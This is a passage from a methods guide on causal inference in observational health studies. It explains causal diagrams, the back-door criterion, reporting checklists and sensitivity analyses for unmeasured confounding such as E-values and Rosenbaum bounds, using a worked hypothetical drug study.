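| Mediator | Drug → Blood marker → Death | Open, as part of the drug's effect | Closed, which removes that part of the effect |
| Collider | Physical health → Care home ← Memory | Closed | Open, which biases the comparison |

A confounder affects both the treatment and the outcome. A mediator is a step on the way from treatment to outcome. A collider is a variable on which two arrows of a path meet. *How to develop causal directed acyclic graphs for observational health research* (Poppe, Steen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a study that recruits older people in care homes. People often move into a home because of poor physical health or poor memory, so a resident who is physically active probably moved in because of poor memory. Among residents, activity will tend to go with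 poor memory even if it doesn't in the general population. Living in a care home is the collider, and the researchers adjusted for it by recruiting only residents. *Healthcare utilization is a collider* describes a similar problem with hospital records, which cover only people who sought care.

### The back-door criterion

A back-door path is a path between treatment and outcome that begins with an arrow into the treatment. It reflects why people got the treatment, so any association it produces is not an effect of the treatment. According to the back-door criterion, as the textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) states it, a set of variables is enough to adjust for if it meets two conditions:

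1. The treatment does not affect any variable in the set, directly or indirectly.
2. Adjusting for the set closes every back-door path.

A path is closed if the analyst adjusts for a variable on it that is not a collider. It is also closed if it contains a collider and the analyst adjusts neither for that collider nor for anything the collider affects. If the DAG is correct and a set meets both conditions, the treated and untreated are exchangeable among people with the same values of the variables in the set.

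Suppose the drug study's records also include a blood marker measured 14 days after diagnosis, which is high in patients who are doing badly. The records still lack frailty. The author draws eight arrows:

- from severity to the drug, the marker and death;
- from the drug to the marker and death;
- from the marker to death;
- from frailty to the marker and death.

The drug affects the marker, so the first condition rules the marker out. For the second condition, the author lists the back-door paths. Only severity has an arrow into the drug, so there are three:

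- drug ← severity → death
- drug ← severity → marker → death
- drug ← severity → marker ← frailty → death

Severity is on all three paths and is not a collider on any of them, so adjusting for it closes them all. The author can therefore estimate the drug's effect without knowing who was frail, even though frailty affects the risk of death.

But if doctors withheld the drug from frail patients, the author has to add an arrow from frailty to the drug. This creates the open path drug ← frailty → death, and only adjusting for frailty closes it.

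| Variables adjusted for | Doctors ignored frailty | Doctors considered frailty |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not valid | Not valid |
| Severity | Valid | Not valid |
| Severity and frailty | Valid | Valid |
| Severity and marker | Not valid | Not valid |
| Severity, marker and frailty | Not valid | Not valid |

The study's exchangeability assumption therefore depends on one missing arrow, from frailty to the drug. The diagram also has no arrow between frailty and severity, but adjusting for severity would still be enough if either affected the other.

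Larger DAGs are harder to work through by hand. In an example from the textbook, one variable is a confounder on a short path and a collider on a longer one, so adjusting for it closes the short path but opens the longer one. The analyst also has to adjust for another variable on the longer path. Once the author has drawn the arrows, free software such as DAGitty can find the valid sets of adjustment variables.

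### When a model gets every available variable

An analyst who gives a flexible model all the recorded variables will include the marker, which predicts death well. Suppose doctors ignored frailty, half of the severe patients in each treatment group are frail, and the drug works only by lowering the marker. The drug cuts the share of patients with a high marker by 40 percentage points, and frailty raises that share by 40 points. A high marker adds 25 points to the risk of death, and frailty adds 30. The overall death rates among severe patients are the same as before, but they look very different once the analyst separates patients with high and low markers.

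| Severe patients | Took the drug | Died | Did not take it | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High marker | 960 | 552 (57.5%) | 560 | 290 (51.8%) |
| Low marker | 2,240 | 408 (18.2%) | 240 | 30 (12.5%) |
| All | 3,200 | 960 (30%) | 800 | 320 (40%) |

The drug lowers the risk of death by 10 points, but after adjustment it seems to raise the risk by 5.7 points. The drug helps patients by moving them from the first row to the second, and a comparison within rows misses this benefit. That alone would make the effect look like zero. The rest of the error comes from frailty. A patient whose marker is high despite the drug is probably frail, so 83% of the treated patients in the first row are frail, compared with 64% of the untreated. In the second row, the shares are 36% and 17%.

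Authors can avoid this mistake by adjusting only for variables measured before treatment, but even these can be colliders. Suppose anxious patients are more likely to ask for the drug and to have already seen a specialist. Suppose also that undiagnosed heart disease leads to specialist visits and raises the risk of death. Past specialist visits are then a collider on a path from the drug to death, and adjusting for them opens that path.

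Hünermund, Louw and Caspi (2021) simulated both kinds of mistake in *Double Machine Learning and Automated Model Selection*. Double machine learning uses one model to predict the outcome and another to predict the treatment. The version they tested selects every variable that helps with either prediction and adjusts for all of them. Each simulated dataset had 1,000 observations and 100 candidate variables, and the true effect was 1. When the ten relevant variables were ordinary confounders, the method had no bias. When they were colliders like the specialist visits, the estimate was too low by 0.12. When they were mediators that shared an unmeasured cause with the outcome, like the marker, the estimate of the direct effect was too low by 0.53. A single collider among the 100 variables lowered the estimate by 0.05, and a single mediator of this kind lowered it by 0.13. These figures depend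 on the strong links assumed in the simulation, so they don't show how large the bias is in practice.

They also reanalysed a study of the gender wage gap, whose original investigators had left out marital status because it probably depends on women's decisions about work. When marital status was available as a control, the method selected it in all six survey waves, and the estimated gap was 10.6% larger on average than in the benchmark regression. Nobody knows the true gap, so this shows only that a single doubtful variable can change the estimate. Hünermund and colleagues conclude that the method is better suited to finding the right functional form for a few controls chosen on theoretical grounds.

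### What a full statement contains

TARGET has no item for a DAG, so the best available guidance is Tennant and colleagues' review of 234 health studies that used DAGs. The table compares the review's eight recommendations with what those studies did.

| Recommendation | What the studies did |
|---|---|
| State the effect of interest in the aims | 48 of 234 (21%) did |
| Make the DAG available | 144 of 234 (62%) did |
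| Include relevant variables even if nobody measured them | 53 of the 144 available DAGs (37%) had an unmeasured variable |
| Arrange the arrows to run in one direction | 49 of 144 (34%) did |
| Assume an arrow between any two variables, and justify omissions | The median DAG had 46% of the possible arrows |
| State the adjustment set the DAG implies | 115 of 234 (49%) did |
| Report the estimate from that exact set, or the nearest available | 101 of 234 (43%) reported one from the exact set |
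| Justify any other set and report its estimate separately | 159 of 234 (68%) based their main results on another set or an unclear one |

The reason for the fifth recommendation is that an arrow allows for an effect of any size, including a tiny one, while leaving it out assumes there is no effect at all. Haber, Wood and colleagues (2020) proposed the DAGWOOD framework to reveal such hidden assumptions. The recommendation may seem backwards because authors are used to providing evidence that an effect exists. Eight of the 144 DAGs cited evidence for at least one arrow.

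Justifying every omitted arrow is too much to ask, however. The average DAG in the review had 12 variables and 29 arrows. Twelve variables make 66 pairs, so a DAG of that size omits 37 arrows, and readers would probably skip 37 justifications. It seems enough to justify an omission when adding the arrow would change the adjustment set. In the drug study, this means explaining why there is no arrow from frailty to the drug.

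Leaving out an arrow can also imply something that authors can test. If doctors ignored frailty, frailty should be unrelated to treatment among patients of the same severity. None of the 234 studies reported testing its DAG against the data. The drug study's author can't do so with the hospital records alone, because the records don't include frailty and the DAG has an arrow between every pair of recorded variables. But some patients may have had a frailty assessment elsewhere that the author could use. A failed test would show that something in the DAG is wrong. A passed test would be weaker evidence that the DAG is right, particularly if few patients were assessed or those patients were unusual.

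A statement for the drug study might read: "We registered the diagram in Figure 1 before we obtained the death records. It includes frailty, which our records lack. We drew no arrow from frailty to the drug because the hospitals' protocol assigned treatment by severity alone, and the ward doctors we consulted said they followed it. We adjusted only for severity, as the diagram implies. We did not adjust for the day-14 marker because the drug affects it. Among 400 patients with a frailty assessment, frailty was unrelated to treatment at each level of severity."

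*A roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases* (2025) notes that not all identifying assumptions can be drawn, so some still need to be stated in words. The arrows don't show whether positivity and consistency hold.

### Newer evidence on practice

The review by Tennant and colleagues covers articles published up to 2017, many of which they found because the articles cited DAGitty. Newer audits suggest that the problems remain. Deng and Du (2026), in *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals*, examined 72 DAGs from *NEJM*, *The Lancet*, *JAMA* and *The BMJ*. The articles gave no support for the arrows in 50 of the DAGs and reported consulting experts for only 11. In 39 of the 72 cases (54%), the analysis adjusted for different variables from those the DAG implied. Nineteen analyses left out a confounder, usually because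 of missing data. Twenty-three added variables, and 16 of these added some that were not confounders. Deng and Du didn't check how much these departures changed the results.

Many other studies with causal questions have no DAG. *Gaps in the usage and reporting of multiple imputation for incomplete data* reviewed 130 papers with such questions, most of them in two leading epidemiology journals, and found that 31% presented a DAG, although 82% identified a set of confounders to adjust for. Journals ask for something less specific than a DAG. According to *Covariate selection strategies and estimands*, *JAMA* requests the scientific rationale for including variables in a regression, and *NEJM* requires authors to describe how they handled measured and unmeasured confounding.

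Authors also get little help with drawing DAGs. Poppe and colleagues found only 11 guides. Most agreed on the first steps: defining the treatment and outcome, adding their common causes, then adding the common causes of every pair of variables already included. Six guides recommend adding arrows one at a time where theory suggests an effect, while two recommend starting with all the arrows and removing the implausible ones. Starting with all the arrows is more work but seems better for reporting, because the author has to think of a reason for each removal.

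None of the guides described how to consult experts, but *Reflection on modern methods* offers some practical advice from a workshop where patients, health professionals, researchers, commissioners and industry representatives drew DAGs for online consultations in the English health service. Only one guide explained how to search the literature. Its protocol, ESC-DAG, starts from a systematic review, turns each study's control variables into a small DAG, and then merges these DAGs. *Directed acyclic graphs in perioperative observational research* examined 19 studies and found no evidence that any had followed ESC-DAG's mapping stage.

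Poppe and colleagues recommend drawing the DAG early, preferably before designing the study, and considering whether it should also show how people entered the study and how measurement errors arose.

### Objections to requiring a DAG

Authors can draw a DAG after they have seen the results and leave out arrows that would weaken their conclusions. Only 26 of the 72 DAGs in Deng and Du's audit came with a statement that the authors had drawn them at the design stage. Feeney and colleagues recommend registering the DAG in advance, which also discourages authors from including only the variables they happen to have. Registration protects less when the records already exist, because nobody can prove that the authors had not looked at them. But even if authors draw the DAG after seeing the results, a doctor who knows that frail patients rarely get the drug can point out that the arrow from frailty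 to treatment is missing.

Disagreement among experts is a more serious problem because different DAGs may imply different adjustment sets. *Let's DAG in* describes a project in which 174 teams analysed the same two datasets and estimated widely varying effects, some in opposite directions, partly because they included different variables. *Reducing bias through directed acyclic graphs* recommends drawing each plausible DAG, checking whether the same adjustment set works for all of them, and presenting each interpretation if it doesn't.

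*A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (Okubo, 2026) turns this into a procedure in which the researcher lists the valid adjustment sets under each rival DAG and classifies each variable as required, optional or forbidden. In the drug study, severity is required and the marker forbidden whether or not doctors considered frailty, while frailty is required if they considered it and optional if they ignored it. Okubo's main example is the wage premium for union members, where economists and sociologists have long disagreed about whether a worker's occupation is a confounder or a mediator. Across all combinations of controls, one estimate in five was negative. But under each of the six DAGs that allowed a valid adjustment, the premium was positive and statistically significant. Under a seventh, in which occupation is a confounder before a worker joins a union and a mediator afterwards, there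 was no valid adjustment set in the data.

Authors could still leave out the DAG that most weakens their finding, so Okubo suggests asking the colleague most likely to dispute the finding to draw a DAG under which it fails. Estimates can also differ between DAGs because of noise. In a simulation where the disputed arrows had no effect, differences between DAGs typically accounted for about half of the spread in the estimates.

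Drawing every variable becomes impractical when there are thousands. *Principles of confounder selection* notes that a complete causal diagram is often unavailable when there are many covariates. Authors can combine similar variables into one point, such as "all diagnoses in the year before treatment". In the review by Tennant and colleagues, 17% of the DAGs combined variables in some form. If authors assume that every earlier variable affects every later one, they can adjust for everything that precedes the treatment, provided that no unmeasured variable affects both the treatment and the outcome or turns an earlier variable into a collider. They can still draw the groups and individually discuss the few variables that predict treatment most strongly.

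A DAG can represent feedback by giving a variable a separate point for each time. If doctors stop the drug in patients whose marker is high on day 14, for example, the marker is a mediator of the first two weeks of treatment and a confounder for the rest. Poppe and colleagues note that ordinary regression generally gives biased estimates here, and that researchers need methods such as inverse probability weighting. *Lost without a cause*, written by people who ran workshops on DAGs, reports that some researchers doubt DAGs can represent feedback, and also reports the complaint that a perfect DAG is impossible. It accepts the complaint but argues that a carefully drawn DAG at least makes the assumptions transparent.

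Another limitation is that several DAGs can fit the same data equally well. In A → B → C, A ← B ← C and A ← B → C, A and C are unrelated among people with the same B, so no test can separate the three. Timing often settles the direction, as it does for a marker measured after treatment began. *A generalized back-door criterion* (2013) extends the back-door rule to whole classes of equivalent graphs, so authors can sometimes find a valid adjustment set without choosing one graph.

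Many economists prefer to write their assumptions as statements about potential outcomes. *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019) notes that the back-door criterion typically leads to familiar methods such as matching and weighting, and that the main difference is that the criterion also selects the variables to adjust for. Economists who rely on a quasi-experiment, in which a rule or accident assigned the treatment, may see no need for this. *Credible causal inference beyond toy models* (2024) replies that researchers can start from the empirical result and draw the DAG it requires, which also shows that the boundary between quasi-experimental and purely observational studies is blurred. A standard should accept written assumptions if they are equally specific. "Among patients of the same severity, doctors ignored frailty" is as specific as the missing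 arrow, but twelve variables are hard to handle in prose.

Others think that DAGs are only common sense and that a registered protocol makes them unnecessary. *From complexity to clarity* argues that DAGs make the underlying knowledge more explicit even then. The mismatches in Deng and Du's audit support this, since a reader could find them only by comparing the DAG with the analysis.

### When an algorithm drew the DAG

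Some researchers use causal discovery, in which an algorithm learns the arrows from data. The PC algorithm, a common choice, starts with a link between every pair of variables. It removes a link if the two variables are unrelated, either overall or among people who share the values of other variables. It then looks for colliders, which it can identify because two unrelated causes become related once the analyst adjusts for their shared effect. The algorithm may leave many links without a direction.

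The method depends on strong assumptions. Svinin, Loo and colleagues (2026), in *Ten quick tips for causal analysis of biomedical omics data*, warn that effects along different paths can cancel out. If the drug prevented deaths by lowering the marker and caused as many through bleeding, the algorithm could find no association between the drug and death and remove a real arrow. PC also assumes that the data include every common cause. If frailty were not recorded, PC would attribute the whole association between the marker and death to arrows among the recorded variables. The fast causal inference algorithm allows for hidden causes but usually leaves more links undecided. Svinin and colleagues advise treating such results as hypotheses to validate later.

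Readers often can't assess these choices. *Causal Discovery in Observational Medical Research* (Liu, Luo and colleagues) reviewed 72 medical studies, of which 27 (37.5%) named no software. Many reported no validation, while others checked whether the graph was stable, asked experts or tried an independent dataset.

Researchers who use a graph learned from data to choose confounders should report the algorithm, the software, the independence test and its threshold, and whether the algorithm allowed for hidden causes. They should list any arrows they imposed or ruled out beforehand, for example because of timing. They need to publish every graph that the algorithm could not distinguish from the one they used, because they chose among these graphs themselves. They should also say whether they estimated the effect from the same patients used to learn the graph, because the usual confidence interval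 ignores uncertainty about the graph.

### Draft wording for a checklist item

For each main causal effect, report:

1. the assumed causal structure, as a diagram or an equally specific list, with the date of the first version and any later changes;
2. the variables in it that the data lack, especially any that could affect both the treatment and the outcome;
3. the reason for each missing arrow that would change the adjustment set if it existed;
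4. the adjustment set that follows, and why it excludes other available variables;
5. the estimate from that set and, separately, the estimate from any other set, with the reason for the departure;
6. the results of any tests of implied independences, or a statement that the data allow none;
7. any rival structure that informed critics would defend, with its adjustment set and estimate, or a statement that the data offer no valid set under it;
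8. if an algorithm learned any of the arrows, its name, software, settings and prior constraints, all the graphs it left open, and how the authors checked them.

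## Reporting how fragile the result is

The causal diagram in the drug study has no arrow from frailty to the drug, and the hospital records can't show whether that is right. But the author can calculate how far the result would move if doctors had kept the drug from frail patients. *Sensitivity analysis for causality in observational studies for regulatory science* (Díaz, Lee and colleagues, 2023) separates this kind of sensitivity analysis from checks on a statistical model, because data can reveal a badly fitting regression but not a missing confounder.

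### A limit on the distortion

Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, worked out the most that a hidden variable can distort a risk ratio. Two numbers go in. For a treatment that seems to prevent deaths, I is how many times more common the hidden variable is among the untreated than among the treated, and R is how many times it multiplies the risk of death. Both apply to patients who are alike on the measured variables. The result is the bounding factor:

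B = (I × R) ÷ (I + R − 1)

The true risk ratio can be at most B times the observed one. (For a treatment that seems harmful, the analyst divides by B to get the lowest possible true ratio.)

The formula follows from an older one for a hidden variable that patients either have or lack, such as frailty. Let s₁ be the share of treated patients who are frail and s₀ the share of untreated patients. Frailty then distorts the risk ratio by the factor

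[1 + (R − 1) × s₀] ÷ [1 + (R − 1) × s₁]

If s₀ can be at most I times s₁, this is largest when every untreated patient is frail (s₀ = 1) and s₁ = 1 ÷ I, which gives B. Ding and VanderWeele proved that no other pattern produces a larger bias, even with several hidden variables or with one that raises risk more in one treatment group than in the other.

In the drug study, 30% of treated severe patients died, against 40% of untreated ones, a risk ratio of 0.75. Suppose that all 800 untreated severe patients were frail, along with half of the 3,200 treated ones, and that 40% of frail patients and 20% of the others die with or without the drug. Then 40% of the untreated and 30% of the treated would die, as in the records, even though the drug has no effect. Here I and R are both 2, so B is 1.33, and 0.75 × 1.33 = 1.

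Unmeasured confounding can also hide a benefit. *A note on a sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding* gives limits in both directions, and equally strong confounding in the opposite direction would put the true ratio at 0.56.

### The E-value

Authors rarely know I and R. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, therefore proposed reporting the E-value, the smallest value that I and R must both reach to explain the whole result away. Let r be the observed risk ratio, or its inverse if the ratio is below 1. Setting I and R to E, and B to r, gives

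E² ÷ (2E − 1) = r

E² − 2rE + r = 0

E = r + √(r × (r − 1))

The equation's other solution is below 1, which makes no sense for a variable that adds to the risk.

The drug study's standardised risks are 14.4% with the drug and 19.0% without it, a ratio of 0.76, so r is 1.32 and the E-value is 1.97. VanderWeele and Ding also recommend reporting the E-value for the end of the confidence interval nearest to no effect. Here the interval runs from about 0.69 to 0.84, and the E-value for 0.84 is 1.68. A study that reports separate effects can also report separate E-values, which in this study are 2.0 for severe patients and 1.8 for mild ones.

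If a hidden variable is more weakly linked to the treatment, it must be more strongly linked to the outcome to erase the result, and vice versa. If frailty were only 1.5 times as common among the untreated, it would have to multiply the risk of death by at least 3.7. With an E-value of 1.97, a variable with both links at that strength could erase the result but wouldn't necessarily do so. A rare condition would distort it much less.

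An association can have a very low P-value and still have a low E-value. VanderWeele and Ding compare two studies of breastfeeding. In one, babies fed only formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of a respiratory infection, which gives an E-value of 7.2 for the estimate and 3.0 for the confidence limit. In the other, breastfed children had a risk ratio for leukaemia of 0.80, with a P-value below 0.001. That association is almost certainly not due to chance, but its E-values are only 1.8 and 1.4, so a modest unmeasured difference between the families could explain it.

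### Is 1.97 a lot?

Readers need a benchmark to interpret the number, and severity is an obvious one in the drug study. Severity is 5.1 times as common among the treated as among the untreated, and it raises the risk of death about eightfold. Leaving it out changes the risk ratio from 0.76 to 2.29, a factor of 3.0 (the bounding factor gives a maximum of 3.4). A factor of only 1.32 would erase the drug's apparent benefit, so a hidden variable much weaker than severity could do so.

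The comparison is about strength, so it doesn't matter that severity made the drug look worse while frailty would make it look better. The author could fairly answer that severity is exceptional, because doctors deliberately prescribe by it, and that little else in the records comes close. That is a reason to show several benchmarks. VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, suggest a table of the measured variables' strongest links with the outcome, and perhaps with the treatment, or figures from earlier studies that did measure the missing variable. According to *How to report E-values for meta-analyses*, the GRADE working group, which sets standards for rating medical evidence, has similarly proposed comparing a meta-analysis's E-value with a measured "reference confounder".

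The benchmark also depends on what a study has already adjusted for. VanderWeele and Ding imagine two studies, each with an E-value of 2.5. One adjusts for education, income, occupation, home ownership and wealth, and the other only for whether the mother went to college. The first is more robust because a hidden variable would have to be that strong even after adjustment for all five.

### Scenarios for a named variable

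Authors who can name the missing variable can do better than an E-value, which, as *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* points out, doesn't correct the estimate. In quantitative bias analysis, the analyst chooses plausible values for the bias and recalculates the effect. Suppose an audit of paper charts suggests that 40% of untreated severe patients were frail, and 20% of treated ones. The formula with s₀ and s₁ then gives these corrected ratios for severe patients:

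| How many times likelier frail patients are to die | Corrected risk ratio |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.75 |
| 1.5 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.88 |
| 3.5 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.08 |

The benefit disappears if frail patients are 3.5 times as likely to die as the others, with death rates of 70% and 20%. The E-value for the same patients is lower, at 2.0, because it allows for the least favourable shares of frail patients in each group, with every untreated patient frail. Knowing something about frailty makes the result look less fragile here, but still not robust. A geriatrician can say whether a ratio of 3.5 is realistic.

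*Maternal Pre-Pregnancy BMI, Offspring Adiposity in Late Childhood, and Age of Weaning* presents mild, moderate and strong scenarios for a hidden variable such as stress or social support. In these scenarios, the variable is 20, 30 or 40 percentage points more common among children whose mothers were overweight. Readers can dispute each of these figures, but they would also want to know why the range stops at 40.

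Sometimes the analyst can choose a parameter that doctors know about. Díaz and colleagues reanalysed a small study of nifurtimox, a drug for Chagas disease, in which more than 90% of the untreated patients had dropped out before the 30-year blood test. They counted all 36 treated patients who dropped out as failures, which left 16 successes among 55 (29%). They varied the share of treated patients who would have cleared the infection without the drug. The benefit stays statistically significant as long as that share is below 19%, and earlier studies estimated it at 5% or less. This is more convincing than most E-values because a specialist can check the 5% figure.

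### Robustness values and Rosenbaum bounds

The E-value suits risk ratios. For linear regression, Cinelli and Hazlett devised the robustness value, which *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* presents alongside the E-value as one of two common statistics. It is the share of the remaining variation that a hidden variable would have to explain, in both the treatment and the outcome, to bring the estimate to zero. The inputs are the estimate's t-statistic and the degrees of freedom (roughly, the number of patients), and the robustness value RV solves

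RV² ÷ (1 − RV) = t² ÷ degrees of freedom

A linear regression of death on the drug and severity gives an effect of −4.6 points with t = 5.4, so RV is 5.3%. Severity explains 35% of the variation in who got the drug, and 11% of the variation in deaths that the drug leaves unexplained. *Anthropogenic landscapes and vector-borne disease dynamics*, a study of human pressure on the environment and disease in Colombia, used a related method and also took its strongest measured confounder as the benchmark.

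For matched patients, the analyst can use Rosenbaum bounds. The analyst assumes that two patients matched on the measured variables could still differ in their odds of treatment by a factor of up to Γ (gamma), and finds the Γ at which the result stops being statistically significant. Suppose the author matches the 800 untreated severe patients to 800 treated ones, and in 368 pairs exactly one patient died. In 224 of these pairs, it was the untreated patient. With no hidden confounding and no drug effect, the expected number is about 184. If Γ is 1.26, a hidden variable could raise the expected number to 205 even with no drug effect, and 224 is then no longer significantly higher.

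Results from real studies are often fragile. In *Disruptive Child Behavior and Income Inequality*, which followed the incomes of families in a parent-training programme, one result would have lost significance if a hidden variable raised the odds of taking part by just over 4%. The most robust result would have stayed significant up to an increase of 28%. In a study from Malawi, *Evaluating the Effect of Appropriate Complementary Feeding Practices on Child Growth*, the threshold, expressed as an odds ratio, was between 1.1 and 1.2 for stunting and between 1.7 and 1.8 for wasting. A drawback of these thresholds is that they also depend on sample size, since a larger study of the same effect stays significant under stronger confounding.

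### Negative controls

A negative control can reveal hidden confounding directly. The analyst repeats the analysis on an outcome that the treatment can't affect but the suspected confounder can. Díaz and colleagues describe a study of COVID-19 vaccines among US veterans. The vaccines can't plausibly prevent infection in the first ten days after vaccination, so a method that finds protection in those days is biased. In the drug study, hip fractures could serve as a negative control, assuming the drug doesn't affect fracture risk. If treated patients had fewer fractures than untreated patients of the same severity, doctors had probably avoided prescribing the drug to frail patients.

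Finding no association with the control outcome is weaker evidence about confounding than finding one. The study may have had too few hip fractures to detect an association, or frailty may affect fractures less than deaths. Authors also need to explain why the suspected confounder would affect the control outcome, because otherwise readers can't interpret the result, whether or not there is an association.

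Some similar-looking checks can't detect confounding. Tjandra and colleagues recommend testing a method on a synthetic treatment with no true effect, for which a sound method should estimate zero. But if a computer assigns that treatment at random, an unmeasured variable such as frailty can't influence who gets it, so the check can expose a faulty method but not a missing variable. Dang, Pham and Nguyen (2026) randomly shuffled the real treatment in data from an online game (*Effect-Level Validation for Causal Discovery in Interactive Telemetry*). Their estimate passed this check, but their simulations with a known effect showed that such checks can't rule out hidden confounding.

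### An interval for each group of patients

Users of causal machine learning usually report many effects, and hidden confounding can affect each one differently. The marginal sensitivity model gives an interval for each effect. *Model-assisted sensitivity analysis for treatment effects under unmeasured confounding* (2022) describes the model's one assumption, that knowing the hidden variable changes a patient's odds of treatment by at most a factor Λ (lambda), compared with the odds given the measured variables alone. If Λ is 1, there is no hidden confounding.

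Severe patients had an 80% chance of getting the drug, which is odds of 4 to 1. With Λ = 1.5, the odds for any severe patient lie between 2.7 and 6, a chance between 73% and 86%. The interval for the CATE then takes four steps:

1. The 800 untreated patients' risk of death on the drug is unknown. Without hidden confounding it would be 30%, as among the treated. Now it can be anywhere from 30% ÷ 1.5 to 30% × 1.5, or 20% to 45%.
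2. In the same way, the 3,200 treated patients' risk without the drug lies between 26.7% and 60%.
3. Averaging over all severe patients, the risk with the drug is 0.8 × 30% plus 0.2 × the range in step 1, which gives 28% to 33%. Without the drug it is 0.2 × 40% plus 0.8 × the range in step 2, or 29.3% to 56%.
4. The CATE lies between 28 − 56 = −28 points and 33 − 29.3 = +3.7 points.

(Survival must stay within the same factor, which narrows some ranges when deaths are common.) The estimate of −10 points thus becomes an interval that includes harm. The interval first reaches zero at Λ = 1.33. With no limit on Λ, it runs from −64 to +36.

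The next table adds the kidney patients from the discussion of CATEs. In the records, the drug seems to help severe patients whose kidneys work and harm those whose kidneys are failing.

| Patients | Estimate (points) | Λ = 1.1 | Λ = 1.5 | Λ at which the interval reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 mild | −1 | −1.4 to −0.6 | −2.6 to +0.9 | 1.25 |
| 3,000 severe, working kidneys | −16 | −19.2 to −13.0 | −31.7 to −4.4 | 1.8 |
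| 1,000 severe, failing kidneys | +8 | +3.7 to +12.5 | −8.8 to +24.5 | 1.2 |

A hospital that followed the estimates would give the drug to the first two groups and withhold it from the third. At Λ = 1.1, this rule holds for everyone. At 1.5, it holds only for severe patients with working kidneys, and either treatment could be right for the other 7,000. For patients with failing kidneys, the recommendation can flip if an unrecorded factor moved their chance of treatment from 80% to 77% or 83%. That is a small shift. If nobody had recorded severity, accounting for it would have required a Λ of 5.1.

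*Bounds on the conditional and average treatment effect with unobserved confounding factors* (Yadlowsky, Namkoong and colleagues, 2018) develops similar bounds that analysts can estimate with any machine learning method, so those who use a causal forest with thousands of variables should still report them. Readers can't go through 10,000 intervals, but an author can report the share of patients whose recommendation still holds at each Λ. In the drug study, that share falls from 100% at Λ = 1.1 to 30% at Λ = 1.5.

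The intervals are wide partly because the model limits only how strongly the hidden variable is linked to treatment, and within that limit allows it to predict death as strongly as possible. *An average-case sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding* (2022) reports the criticism that a single unusual kind of patient can determine the parameter, and limits the average deviation instead of the largest. Limiting the largest deviation is probably the better default for recommendations to individuals, since any given patient may be an unusual one.

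Choosing Λ is difficult, but trial results can help. *Hidden yet quantifiable* (2023) uses them to estimate the minimum strength of the confounding. If a trial in comparable severe patients found a reduction of 2 points instead of 10, Λ would have to be at least 1.25, because no smaller value gives an interval that includes −2.

### Objections to the E-value

The E-value is the easiest of these analyses to report, and it has attracted the most criticism. One objection is that it ignores everything researchers know about the confounders. Sjölander and Greenland (2022), in *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?*, note that it is only a transformation of the risk ratio. They tested it on data from 288,253 Swedish cancer patients, asking whether anti-inflammatory painkillers lead to psychiatric diagnoses. They treated 14 recorded variables as the complete set of confounders, which gave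 a true risk ratio of 1.15, and then pretended that some were missing.

With all 14 missing, the risk ratio was 1.24, a bias of only 7%, and the E-value was 1.79. But the 14 variables together had values of 9.9 for I and 261 for R. I and R are maxima over every combination of the hidden variables, so they become very large when there are many such variables, even if the actual bias is small. A reader who correctly judged the hidden variables to be far stronger than 1.79 would have wrongly dismissed the association. For the same reason, a large E-value gives little reassurance when many variables are missing.

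VanderWeele and Mathur accept part of this criticism, saying that the E-value works best when researchers know of one missing confounder or none, and that data missing three or four important confounders are the wrong data for the question. Their reply addresses the worry about false comfort better than the worry about false alarm, since even the unadjusted analysis of the Swedish data was nearly right.

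Other critics worry about thoughtless use. *Limitations and misinterpretations of E-values for sensitivity analyses of observational studies* warns that automation may give authors an excuse not to think about confounding. VanderWeele and Ding deliberately set no cut-off, but some authors cite one. *Geotemporospatial and causal inferential epidemiological overview and survey of USA cannabis* cites a threshold of 1.25 for potentially causal effects, which any risk ratio above 1.04 would pass. *Association between the serum uric acid-to-creatinine ratio index*, a 2026 study of pre-eclampsia, calls an association with an E-value of 1.73 "moderately robust" without comparing that value with the strength of a measured confounder.

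The E-value also covers only confounding, as VanderWeele and Ding say. The useless drug described earlier, which seemed to halve mortality because of immortal time, has a risk ratio of 0.5 and therefore an E-value of 3.4, well above the 1.97 for the drug that may actually work. An author who got the start of follow-up wrong could publish that 3.4 in good faith, so the E-value should never replace the items on study design.

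### What authors report and conclude

Many authors report no sensitivity analysis. *A review on the utility of sensitivity analysis in trauma research* cites an evaluation of 135 articles from medical and health economics journals, of which 27% included any sensitivity analysis. Ren and colleagues found that statistical checks for unmeasured confounding are uncommon even in trial emulations.

Authors who report E-values seldom conclude that their result is in doubt. *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies* (Blum, Tan and Ioannidis, 2020) examined 87 papers with 516 E-values. Authors concluded that confounding probably threatened any of their main conclusions in only 14 papers, and they compared the E-values with the strength of confounders known in their field in only 19. The median E-value was 1.82 where authors thought confounding unlikely to matter and 1.88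 where they thought it likely, which suggests that the size of the E-value had little influence on their conclusions.

Blum and colleagues matched 69 of the 87 papers that reported E-values to others from the same journal issues, and 52 of the matched papers did not comment on unmeasured confounding. VanderWeele and Mathur, who defend the E-value, call this troubling. They also note that 33 of the 87 papers gave E-values only for the estimate and not for the confidence interval. They suspect that researchers calculate E-values and publish them when they are large, and expect this to continue until editors require some sensitivity analysis from everyone.

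Both sides are largely right, and they agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. Reporting an E-value without interpreting it adds almost nothing, because readers can calculate it from the risk ratio. Still, requiring every causal study to include a sensitivity analysis for hidden confounding would be an improvement, if authors had to interpret the results and could choose the method.

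### What a complete report contains

Readers need to know which assumption the author relaxed, how far and why that far, how strong the measured confounders are on the same scale, and where the conclusion changes. Díaz and colleagues recommend fixing the range of departures from the assumption before the analysis, as does the causal roadmap. They also prefer parameters with a scientific meaning. One study they discuss instead relied on the odds of getting a blood pressure drug rising by a factor of 1.01 for each unit of a patient's potential blood pressure, and hardly any doctor could say whether that is plausible.

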